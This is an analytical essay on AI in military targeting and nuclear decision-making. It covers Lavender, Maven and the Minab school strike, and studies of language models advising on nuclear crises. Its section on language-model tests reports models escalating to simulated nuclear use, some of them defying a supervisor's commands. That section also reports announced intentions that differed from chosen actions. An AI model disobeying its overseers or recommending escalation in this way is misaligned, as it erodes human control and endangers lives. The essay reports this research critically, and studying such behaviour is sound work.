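Much of the public argument about hurried approval concerns Lavender, a system the Israeli military used in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in +972 Magazine and Local Call based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender had at one point marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that a check on a sample had found it wrong about 10 per cent of the time. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target,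 mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues also think the reports of approvals in seconds were probably wrong. Citing a December 2024 Washington Post article, they attribute the results to the confidence level Israeli commanders chose to accept.

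No public record of approval times confirms or refutes the 20-second figure, so it remains an allegation. It would be serious if true, because at that speed a single officer could get through 37,000 names in 26 eight-hour shifts, and an error rate of 10 per cent would mean about 3,700 people wrongly marked. But the explanation that Kahn and colleagues prefer still leaves a problem of control, because if commanders decide that a 90 per cent chance of being right is good enough, they have accepted most of the mistakes before any officer opens a file.

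Abraham's sources also said the army had set limits on how many civilians a strike could kill. They said that in the early weeks of the war it allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a junior militant and, on several occasions, more than 100 for a senior commander. The Israeli military replied that it assessed the expected harm separately for each strike, and rejected the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. The evidence for a limit is stronger than the evidence for the 20 seconds. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an order issued on 7 October 2023, the day of Hamas's attack on Israel, let mid-ranking officers endanger up to 20 civilians in a strike. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed after the attack but said it had continued to follow the law.

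A casualty limit is itself a delegated decision. Whoever sets it at 20 allows officers below him to accept 20 deaths without asking, and does so before knowing who lives in any of the houses. The NATO commander in the Kosovo war had a similar threshold, but he was a four-star general and 19 governments were watching the target list. Judging such a limit requires knowing who may use it, how often, and for what kind of target. A limit of 15 applied to 1,000 strikes permits up to 15,000 civilian deaths, and nobody in the chain of command need have considered that total.

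A limit on civilian deaths can be compatible with the legal ban on disproportionate harm if officers treat it as a ceiling and still ask whether killing the militant justifies the expected civilian deaths. Under pressure to produce targets, they may treat any number below the limit as acceptable. They also depend on an estimate of how many people are in the building. The Times reported that Israeli officers often relied on a crude statistical model of how many civilians remained in an area. If the estimate is too low, a strike approved as within the limit could kill many more civilians than the limit allows.

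### A thousand nominations a day

Software changes the conditions for approval mostly by producing more targets, often for fewer people to approve. Before the Iran war, an American army corps using the Maven Smart System matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq with a staff of 20, where the earlier cell had needed more than 2,000, according to research that Kahn and colleagues cite.

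Suppose a headquarters receives 1,000 target nominations a day and has ten reviewers, each working an eight-hour shift. They can spend an average of at most 4.8 minutes on each target. If 100 of the nominations are wrong and the reviewers catch one error in five, they will stop 20 wrong targets and approve the other 80.

If the reviewers reject none of the correct nominations, they will approve 980 targets, of which about 8 per cent will be wrong, compared with 10 per cent without any review. An official could truthfully say that a person was in the loop for each of the 980 strikes.

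The headquarters would need 63 reviewers to give each target half an hour. If the software instead produced 5,000 nominations a day, roughly the capacity that Katrina Manson reports for Maven with language models, ten reviewers would have under a minute for each. At the same rates of error and detection, they would let 400 wrong targets through. Whoever sets the daily number of targets and the number of reviewers therefore affects the number of mistakes more than any single reviewer does.

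The detection rate of one in five is an assumption, and more time would not necessarily raise it. An extra 25 minutes helps a reviewer who can look at a recent photograph or call someone who knows the area, but does little for one who can only reread the same file.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli attacks on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. The strike killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, an American cruise missile that Iran does not have, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

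The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility for the strike. The most detailed account of how it happened comes from unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation, who spoke to Bloomberg. Their account appears in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The Pentagon has not released its report, so outsiders cannot check the officials' account against it, but satellite images independently support one important part.

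The school stood on land that was once part of a compound of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's most powerful military force. Commercial satellite images show that it was walled off from the base and had separate entrances by 2017. A picture from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a soccer pitch. One American analyst recorded changes in 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

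In late February 2026 the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening attack, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The officials said this left less time to finalise targets. Work on target lists that had taken staff hours in earlier wars took several minutes. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven with its old label, and it was among the targets recommended for the first day. Some people at Central Command, the headquarters running the war, expected Maven to warn them if intelligence was out of date or inconsistent. The officials could not explain why those people expected this.

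Hegseth's cuts to the civilian-harm programme had also reduced Central Command's team from ten people to one, and nobody from the team reviewed the site. A review was not required, and the officials did not know whether one would have caught the mistake.

None of this establishes that AI chose the school. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* makes the same point, which fits the military's position that commanders make the final decision. People had put the wrong label in the database years earlier, and nobody had corrected it. Palantir, which makes Maven, said it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The officials allege that the software helped carry an old mistake through the process quickly, and that some staff relied on it for a check it did not perform. If they are right,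 this was an error of omission, a kind the West Point experiment could not measure.

The approval of the Minab target fell short of the conditions for control in several ways. Independent information existed, but not where reviewers would see it, and they had little time. Some of them misunderstood their own equipment, a failure of competence that even an experienced officer could share. No public evidence shows whether anyone had doubts and felt unable to object. The shortage of time began with a political decision about the size of the opening attack, so closer civilian control of the campaign would not in itself have protected the school.

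The published death tolls differ mainly because of when people counted:

| Source of the count | When | Total killed | Children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian authorities, to the New York Times | March 2026 | At least 175 | Not specified |
| Iranian officials in Geneva | March 2026 | Not specified | 168 |
| Prosecutor in Minab | April 2026 | 156 | 120 pupils |
| Airwars, a group that documents civilian deaths | By about August 2026 | 157 | 123 |

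Human Rights Watch relayed the first figure and Reuters (2026) the second. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) gives the prosecutor's breakdown of 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and a teacher's unborn child. Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* describes months of work to identify victims by name. The later counts are more reliable because Iran's own prosecutor lowered the total and an outside group, working from names, reached a total within one of his. The small remaining difference in the number of children may come from who was counted as a pupil. A reasonable estimate is about 155 to 157 dead, including at least 120 children.

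In September a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and therefore a war crime. It said that the failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that the report is not binding, and no court has ruled on the case. The White House dismissed the report and said only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict.

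It is unclear whether anyone will have to answer for the approval. In October Hegseth's advisers told Pentagon staff they intended to withhold the internal report until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Both houses of Congress had draft provisions that would force its release. The Pentagon had publicised the 13,000 targets hit in the first weeks of the war. But by late November it had still given no public explanation of the school strike, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian summary of reporting by The Atlantic.

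### Using machines to check the targets

Defenders of AI in targeting can fairly reply that people make terrible mistakes without it. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a 2009 firefight in Afghanistan in which he authorised his platoon to fire at what he believed were enemy fighters. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun crew all supported that belief. His soldiers hit the wrong position and wounded two American Rangers. He immediately told his commander that the decision had been his own. Ramos opposes letting machines make such decisions, but thinks software comparing the reports might have detected a contradiction.

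This kind of help could have been useful at Minab. A program can compare the dates of target files with the latest satellite images without the fatigue that affects people, and a fairly simple one could have sent the school back to an analyst. After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine old intelligence and check for reasons to disqualify a target. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these functions had already caught some anomalies. There are no published figures on how many errors they catch or miss.

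Whether such a check reduces mistakes overall depends partly on how reviewers respond to it. In the invented example, 80 wrong targets got through. If a program first removes 60 of the 100 errors and reviewers still catch one in five of the rest, only 32 get through. Even if the reviewers relax and catch just one in twenty, 38 get through, which is still less than half the original number. But if the program removes only 10 errors and the reviewers relax just as much, about 86 wrong targets get through, more than without the check.

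If reviewers relax that much, the program has to find at least 16 of the 100 errors to help. Before a war, an armed force could test its reviewers by adding files it knows to be wrong to their queue, as airports test baggage screeners with images of weapons. It would then know how many errors its reviewers catch with and without the program, and how quickly that number falls as the queue gets longer.

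## Whether machines make escalation more likely

Between nuclear powers, an error like the one behind the Minab school strike could also widen the war. Machines could cause escalation by acting before leaders can intervene, by giving leaders false information, or by recommending or choosing more force than leaders would have used without them. A promise that a person will always decide whether to use nuclear weapons helps keep a machine from making that decision, but it helps much less if a machine has started a conventional battle or sent a president a warning of incoming missiles.

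### Forces that act before leaders can intervene

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a 2020 report by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, describes a wargame set in a future crisis in East Asia. The players acted as governments and commanded forces that included many autonomous weapons. They chose how much freedom to give the machines and changed it to signal their resolve. The speed of the machines led to escalation that the players had not intended. The researchers also thought machines would be worse than people at recognising an opponent's attempts to calm a crisis. One game with imaginary weapons can illustrate how such a crisis might develop, but not how likely it is.

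Suppose each side's drones need 30 seconds to detect an attack and answer it, while reaching a minister and explaining what has happened might take ten minutes. The drones could exchange 20 strikes in that time. The minister could still order them to stop, but the two countries would already be in a battle that neither government chose.

A machine could make nuclear escalation more likely even if it has nothing to do with nuclear weapons. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Herbert Lin (2025), a Stanford researcher on technology and national security, gives the example of an AI authorized to attack satellites that help to aim conventional weapons. He argues that if the enemy's nuclear forces depend on the same satellites, its leaders may take the loss as preparation for a nuclear attack. Barry Posen feared the same misunderstanding when NATO planned to hunt Soviet submarines,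 but a submarine hunt would have given leaders days to reconsider.

In May 2025 India fired BrahMos supersonic cruise missiles at Pakistan, and one strike hit an air base in Rawalpindi, near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said afterwards that his country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the missile carried a nuclear warhead (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025, *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*). The missiles reportedly used AI for guidance and target recognition, but the time was short because they were fast and the distance was small. Su and colleagues infer that Pakistan now has a strong incentive to automate more of its response, which would add machine errors to a decision that people already have too little time to make.

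Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect competition between the United States and China to shorten decision times further and to tempt states that are falling behind to automate even a nuclear launch. They cite the Soviet Dead Hand as a precedent, although by the best account duty officers still had to decide whether to launch. Their forecast depends on governments being more afraid of acting too late than of acting by mistake.

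Uncrewed weapons can also make restraint easier. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. President Trump prepared a retaliatory strike and then called it off, saying that killing about 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. He might have found it harder to call off the strike if a pilot had died, as one did over Cuba in 1962. But this advantage exists only if a leader has time to choose the response.

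### The false alarm of September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, computers in a bunker south of Moscow reported that the United States had launched a missile at the Soviet Union, and then four more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had to tell his superiors whether the warning was genuine. He reported a false alarm, although he later said he had not been certain. He doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with five missiles, he knew the satellite system was new and unreliable, and ground radars had not confirmed the launches. The satellites had probably mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for rocket flames.

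Petrov decided only what to report. He had no authority to launch Soviet missiles, although popular accounts sometimes say he refused to launch them. The decision to retaliate belonged to the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, and the most senior commanders, who might have waited for radar confirmation. Nobody knows whether they would have fired if Petrov had called the warning genuine. His report still mattered because they would have had only minutes to question it, and because a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. Most of the details come from Petrov, who told the story years later.

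Petrov used knowledge that was not in the satellite data, such as what an American first strike would probably look like. Lin makes a similar point about an American false alarm in November 1979, when someone loaded a training tape into a working warning computer. He thinks an AI that combined all the sensor data would almost certainly have reported a real attack, because a realistic tape imitates the data a real attack would produce. But officers in 1979 contacted the radar and satellite stations directly and found that they had detected nothing. An AI could have found the same only if it received data from the stations themselves and not just the computer's output.

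Even a very accurate warning system would produce mostly false alarms if attacks were rare. Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack is one in a thousand each year, and a system detects 99 per cent of attacks but gives an average of one false alarm every ten years. It will average 0.00099 true alarms and 0.1 false ones a year, so only about 1 per cent of its alarms will be real. If better software cuts false alarms to one a century, about 9 per cent will be real. That is a useful improvement, but a leader who trusted every alarm would still usually be wrong. An alarm is more believable during a crisis because an attack is more likely then, but leaders may have less time to check it.

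AI could sort sensor data faster and give leaders more time to think. Su and colleagues acknowledge this benefit but point out that history offers very few nuclear crises from which software could learn. An enemy might also corrupt its training data. Developers can test a tank-recognition program against thousands of photographs of real tanks, but they have no comparable records of a large nuclear attack. They would have to train and test a warning system largely on simulations, which contain assumptions about how an attack would begin.

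### Early tests of language models

A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program that produces text using patterns learned from large amounts of writing. Staff could ask one to summarise intelligence or suggest responses to a crisis, so researchers have tested what these models recommend.

Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five models play the governments of invented countries, while another model described the consequences of their actions. The five models could negotiate trade agreements, send messages, carry out cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) reports that all five showed some escalation, occasionally with little warning. Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, and violent or nuclear ones were rare. The same paper describes a 2025 study by Xu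 and colleagues of 12 newer models, some of which launched simulated nuclear strikes even against a supervisor's commands. Models designed to reason at greater length were not reliably safer.

Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national security experts in a fictional conflict between the United States and China with no nuclear options. The models' choices could be more aggressive than the experts', and they shifted when the researchers changed the scenario. All these early models are now obsolete, so the studies are mainly useful for showing that the problem occurred in more than one company's models.

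### Three models in 21 nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set three models against one another: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair played six games, and each model also played a copy of itself. The models acted as the leaders of two invented nuclear superpowers, one with better technology and the other with stronger conventional forces.

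On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time. The 30 actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each a number for his own analysis, with 0 for a return to the starting position, 450 for the use of tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 for all-out war, but the models saw only written descriptions. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more escalatory one and notified only the affected side.

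At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. The opponent de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear threats and strikes. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, however badly it was losing. The closest any model came was to return to the starting position, which made up about 7 per cent of all choices.

Nine games had no stated deadline, and 12 had one. The results differed greatly:

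| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games with tactical nuclear use by the model | Deliberate choices of all-out war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 1 |

The win figures exclude games between copies of the same model. The deadline changed GPT-5.2's behaviour most. Its highest action in a typical game was 175 on Payne's scale without a deadline, well short of nuclear use, and 900 with one, above the level for threatening a strategic nuclear attack. In one game without a deadline, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns and neither went beyond nuclear signalling, although one was slowly losing territory.

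The experiment does not show whether the deadline itself made GPT-5.2 more aggressive. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, some of which also involved the survival of a regime or fear of a first strike, and he acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. A cleaner test would run the same scenario many times with and without the deadline.

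GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because an accident in the simulation raised its chosen action, rated 725 in the first game and 950 in the second, to 1,000. Payne presents the first game as a surprise attack by a model that had built up a reputation for restraint. But on the last turn the model announced and chose the same action, so the accident created the gap between what it announced and what happened. His figures for all-out war count both accidents, and his figures for tactical use may include others, since 86 per cent of the games had at least one accident.

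### The same question asked five times

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues asked simpler questions on a much larger scale in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026). Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, and others reviewed them. Seventy-six are about how far a nuclear state should escalate. The rest cover arms control, stopping another country's nuclear programme and deciding whether to build nuclear weapons.

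For each escalation scenario, a model recommends one of five responses: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The researchers varied which real country makes the decision and added sentences to some versions, which produced 9,514 prompts across all four subjects. They gave every prompt to eight American and Chinese models five times, shuffling the answer options each time. No answer counts as correct. The main escalation score is the share of answers that recommend threatening or using nuclear weapons, weighting every scenario equally.

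That share ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Almost all of these responses were threats. Every model recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2 per cent of responses, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. A model's results on escalation did not predict its answers to other questions. GLM and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to cooperate on arms control about 70 per cent of the time, although Gemini recommended no escalation more often than any other model. Nearly every response from every model opposed building nuclear weapons.

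A model's five answers to the same escalation prompt matched in only 43 per cent of cases. In 24 per cent, a model recommended a nuclear option at least once and a non-nuclear one at least once. A minister who received only one of these answers could not tell that a second request might have produced a different one. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of its responses.

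Changing the country had a larger effect than changing the wording. Averaged over the models, the nuclear share was about 31 per cent when North Korea had to decide and 10 per cent when the United States did. The difference may reflect prejudice in the training data, or it may be reasonable, because countries have different nuclear policies. In a smaller follow-up test, a quarter of the responses for China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

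Jensen and colleagues also told the models that the state's survival was in danger and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response. Adding this information raised the nuclear share by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM, and had no statistically significant effect on the other five. The researchers cite a separate study in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when told to reason in Japanese instead of English. This inconsistency makes those models hard to rely on as advisers, whichever answer is better.

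### From a simulation to a real crisis

The two studies seem to disagree, since nuclear use was almost universal in one and very rare in the other. The number of decisions partly explains the difference. An average game in Payne's tournament lasted about 16 turns, so the two sides together made about 31 choices. If each choice had an independent 2 per cent chance of being nuclear use, the chance of at least one in a game would be 1 − 0.98³¹, or about 47 per cent. A low rate per decision can therefore become a high rate per crisis, but 47 per cent is still well short of the 95 per cent that Payne observed. The rest probably comes from the set-up, in which an opponent kept escalating and the rules declared a winner.

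A simulation may exaggerate the danger of real advice. The models in the tournament played leaders with assigned personalities, one of them described as unpredictable, and in some scenarios they were told that an opportunity might not return. A program used for military advice would have different instructions. In the benchmark, the models could not ask for more information, consult an ally or make a conditional offer. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of prompts, the models chose it in 19 per cent of escalation responses, often to combine the listed options or attach conditions. Neither study had people play under the same rules, so neither can show whether the models were more aggressive than the officials they might advise. American officials in Cold War games were often reluctant to use nuclear weapons, but they faced different questions.

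A real leader can also reject the advice, as Kennedy rejected the Joint Chiefs' advice in 1962. A model that gave the same advice would be dangerous only if its advice carried more weight than the generals' did or reached the president without the civilian objections.

Simulations could also understate the danger. If several departments used the same model, a president might hear the same recommendation from the Pentagon, the State Department and the intelligence agencies and mistake it for independent agreement. Automation bias could make the advice harder to reject. A program that always lists a nuclear threat among five possible responses may also make such threats seem ordinary, even if it never recommends one. Neither study measured this effect.

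The published studies are better evidence that models can escalate, and that small changes can alter their answers, than of how often a deployed system would escalate. Governments therefore need to test the system they intend to use, with its own instructions, data and users, and repeat the tests whenever the supplier changes the model.

### What the nuclear states have promised

Seven of the nine nuclear states have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, as Jensen and colleagues note. Israel and North Korea have not. The promises differ in scope, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026), which collects the wording:

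| Who and when | What people are to control |
|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, August 2022 | "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use |
| Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, November 2024 | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" |
| US Congress, defence authorisation act for 2025 | Execution of the president's decisions, through "positive human actions" |
| China, November 2025 | "all relevant weapons systems", with people taking ultimate responsibility |
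| India, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons" |
| United States, May 2026 | "informing and executing the President's decisions" to start or end nuclear use |
| Russia, 2026 | The field of nuclear weapons, in which human judgement is to "play a decisive role" |

Pakistan supports the principle and has urged every nuclear state to endorse it. Britain separately promised in June 2022 to maintain "human political control" of its nuclear weapons however it used AI.

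The 2022 statement by the three Western governments is among the broadest, because it covers the information behind a decision as well as the decision itself. It is weakened by the word "critical", which the governments did not define. Biden and Xi affirmed human control only over the decision. Their understanding was politically important as their countries' first on the subject, but it has no enforcement mechanism and does not mention warning, planning or advice.

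Section 1638 of the American defence act is a statement of policy that AI "should not compromise" the principle of human action in carrying out the president's decisions. It binds officials more than a summit statement does, but as worded it concerns what happens after the president has decided. An officer turning a key would satisfy it even if software had detected the attack, drawn up the options and recommended one.

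The Trump administration reaffirmed the American policy in May 2026 in a report for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The report kept the reference to informing the president but dropped the earlier phrase "all actions critical to". The change may be insignificant, but it could allow an official to argue that one person somewhere in the process is enough, whereas the older wording required a person at each critical step.

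Russia's position is the hardest to interpret. In December 2024 it described human control as an important limit on military AI but objected to including terms such as "meaningful human control" in international agreements because they have no clear legal definition. In October 2025, Su and colleagues still listed Russia and India among the states without a clear official position on AI and nuclear weapons. Both countries have since made general commitments, but neither has explained which tasks a machine may perform.

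In December 2025 the UN General Assembly urged nuclear states to publish policies ensuring that AI in their command systems would not start a decision to use nuclear weapons by itself. In September 2026 Kimball, the head of the Arms Control Association, found in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that these states still had not agreed on definitions or held sustained talks on putting the principle into practice.

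### What a human decision leaves to machines

Lin describes an arrangement that would satisfy most of these promises. Software collects data from satellites and radars, concludes that an attack is under way and sends the president a confident recommendation. The president makes the decision, but all his information comes from the system whose reliability is in question, so he has no independent reason to reject the recommendation.

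In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command told Congress that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission of analysing large amounts of data, according to Kimball's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). It is unclear from the statement whether the software assesses warnings, helps choose nuclear targets or only handles more routine information.

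Lin nevertheless opposes a general ban. He regards handing a launch decision to a computer as absurd, and a word processor that completes an officer's sentences as harmless, and thinks the useful argument concerns everything in between. He considers an application less risky if:

- mistakes would have small consequences;
- companies already use something similar;
- people have time to review the results;
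- someone can check the results against known facts;
- the rest of the system works without it;
- another safeguard can limit the damage if it fails.

Software that predicts when a missile part will wear out does well on most of these. AI could also strengthen human control by recognising the people allowed to enter a weapons store, or by flagging signs that someone with access to nuclear weapons has become unreliable so that a person can investigate. Refusing such uses would give up some protection against theft or unauthorised use in order to avoid a danger they do not pose.

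Kimball wants firmer boundaries. He would keep AI that assists early warning physically disconnected from the authority to launch, and forbid the use of AI in selecting targets for nuclear war plans or choosing new ones during a war. He also wants governments to report regularly on the AI they use. He does not think leaders can rely on national policies that the next government may change.

The two men would probably agree about a worn-out missile part, but they disagree about planning in peacetime. Lin considers preplanned target selection safer than selection during an attack because people have time to check the results. But American planners had time during the Cold War, and their lists still included unnecessary targets. Target selection also does badly on Lin's other criteria, since mistakes could kill millions and nobody can compare a nuclear plan with the results of a previous nuclear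 war. By his own criteria, it belongs closer to the prohibited end than he puts it.

Lin's strongest objection to an international ban is that nobody could verify it. Satellites can photograph missile silos, but an inspector cannot tell what a computer does without examining its code, which a government could disguise. A treaty would therefore give the United States little assurance about Russian or Chinese software. The objection does not apply to rules a country makes for itself, because a government that keeps warning software away from its launch system reduces its own risk of launching a mistaken attack whether or not its rivals do the same.

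Both also see a danger in forces that must launch quickly. Missiles in fixed silos are vulnerable to a first strike, so a president may feel pressure to fire them before a reported attack arrives. Lin takes no position on whether to scrap them, but observes that a country without such missiles would have less to fear from a false warning, because its leaders could wait to see whether anything exploded.
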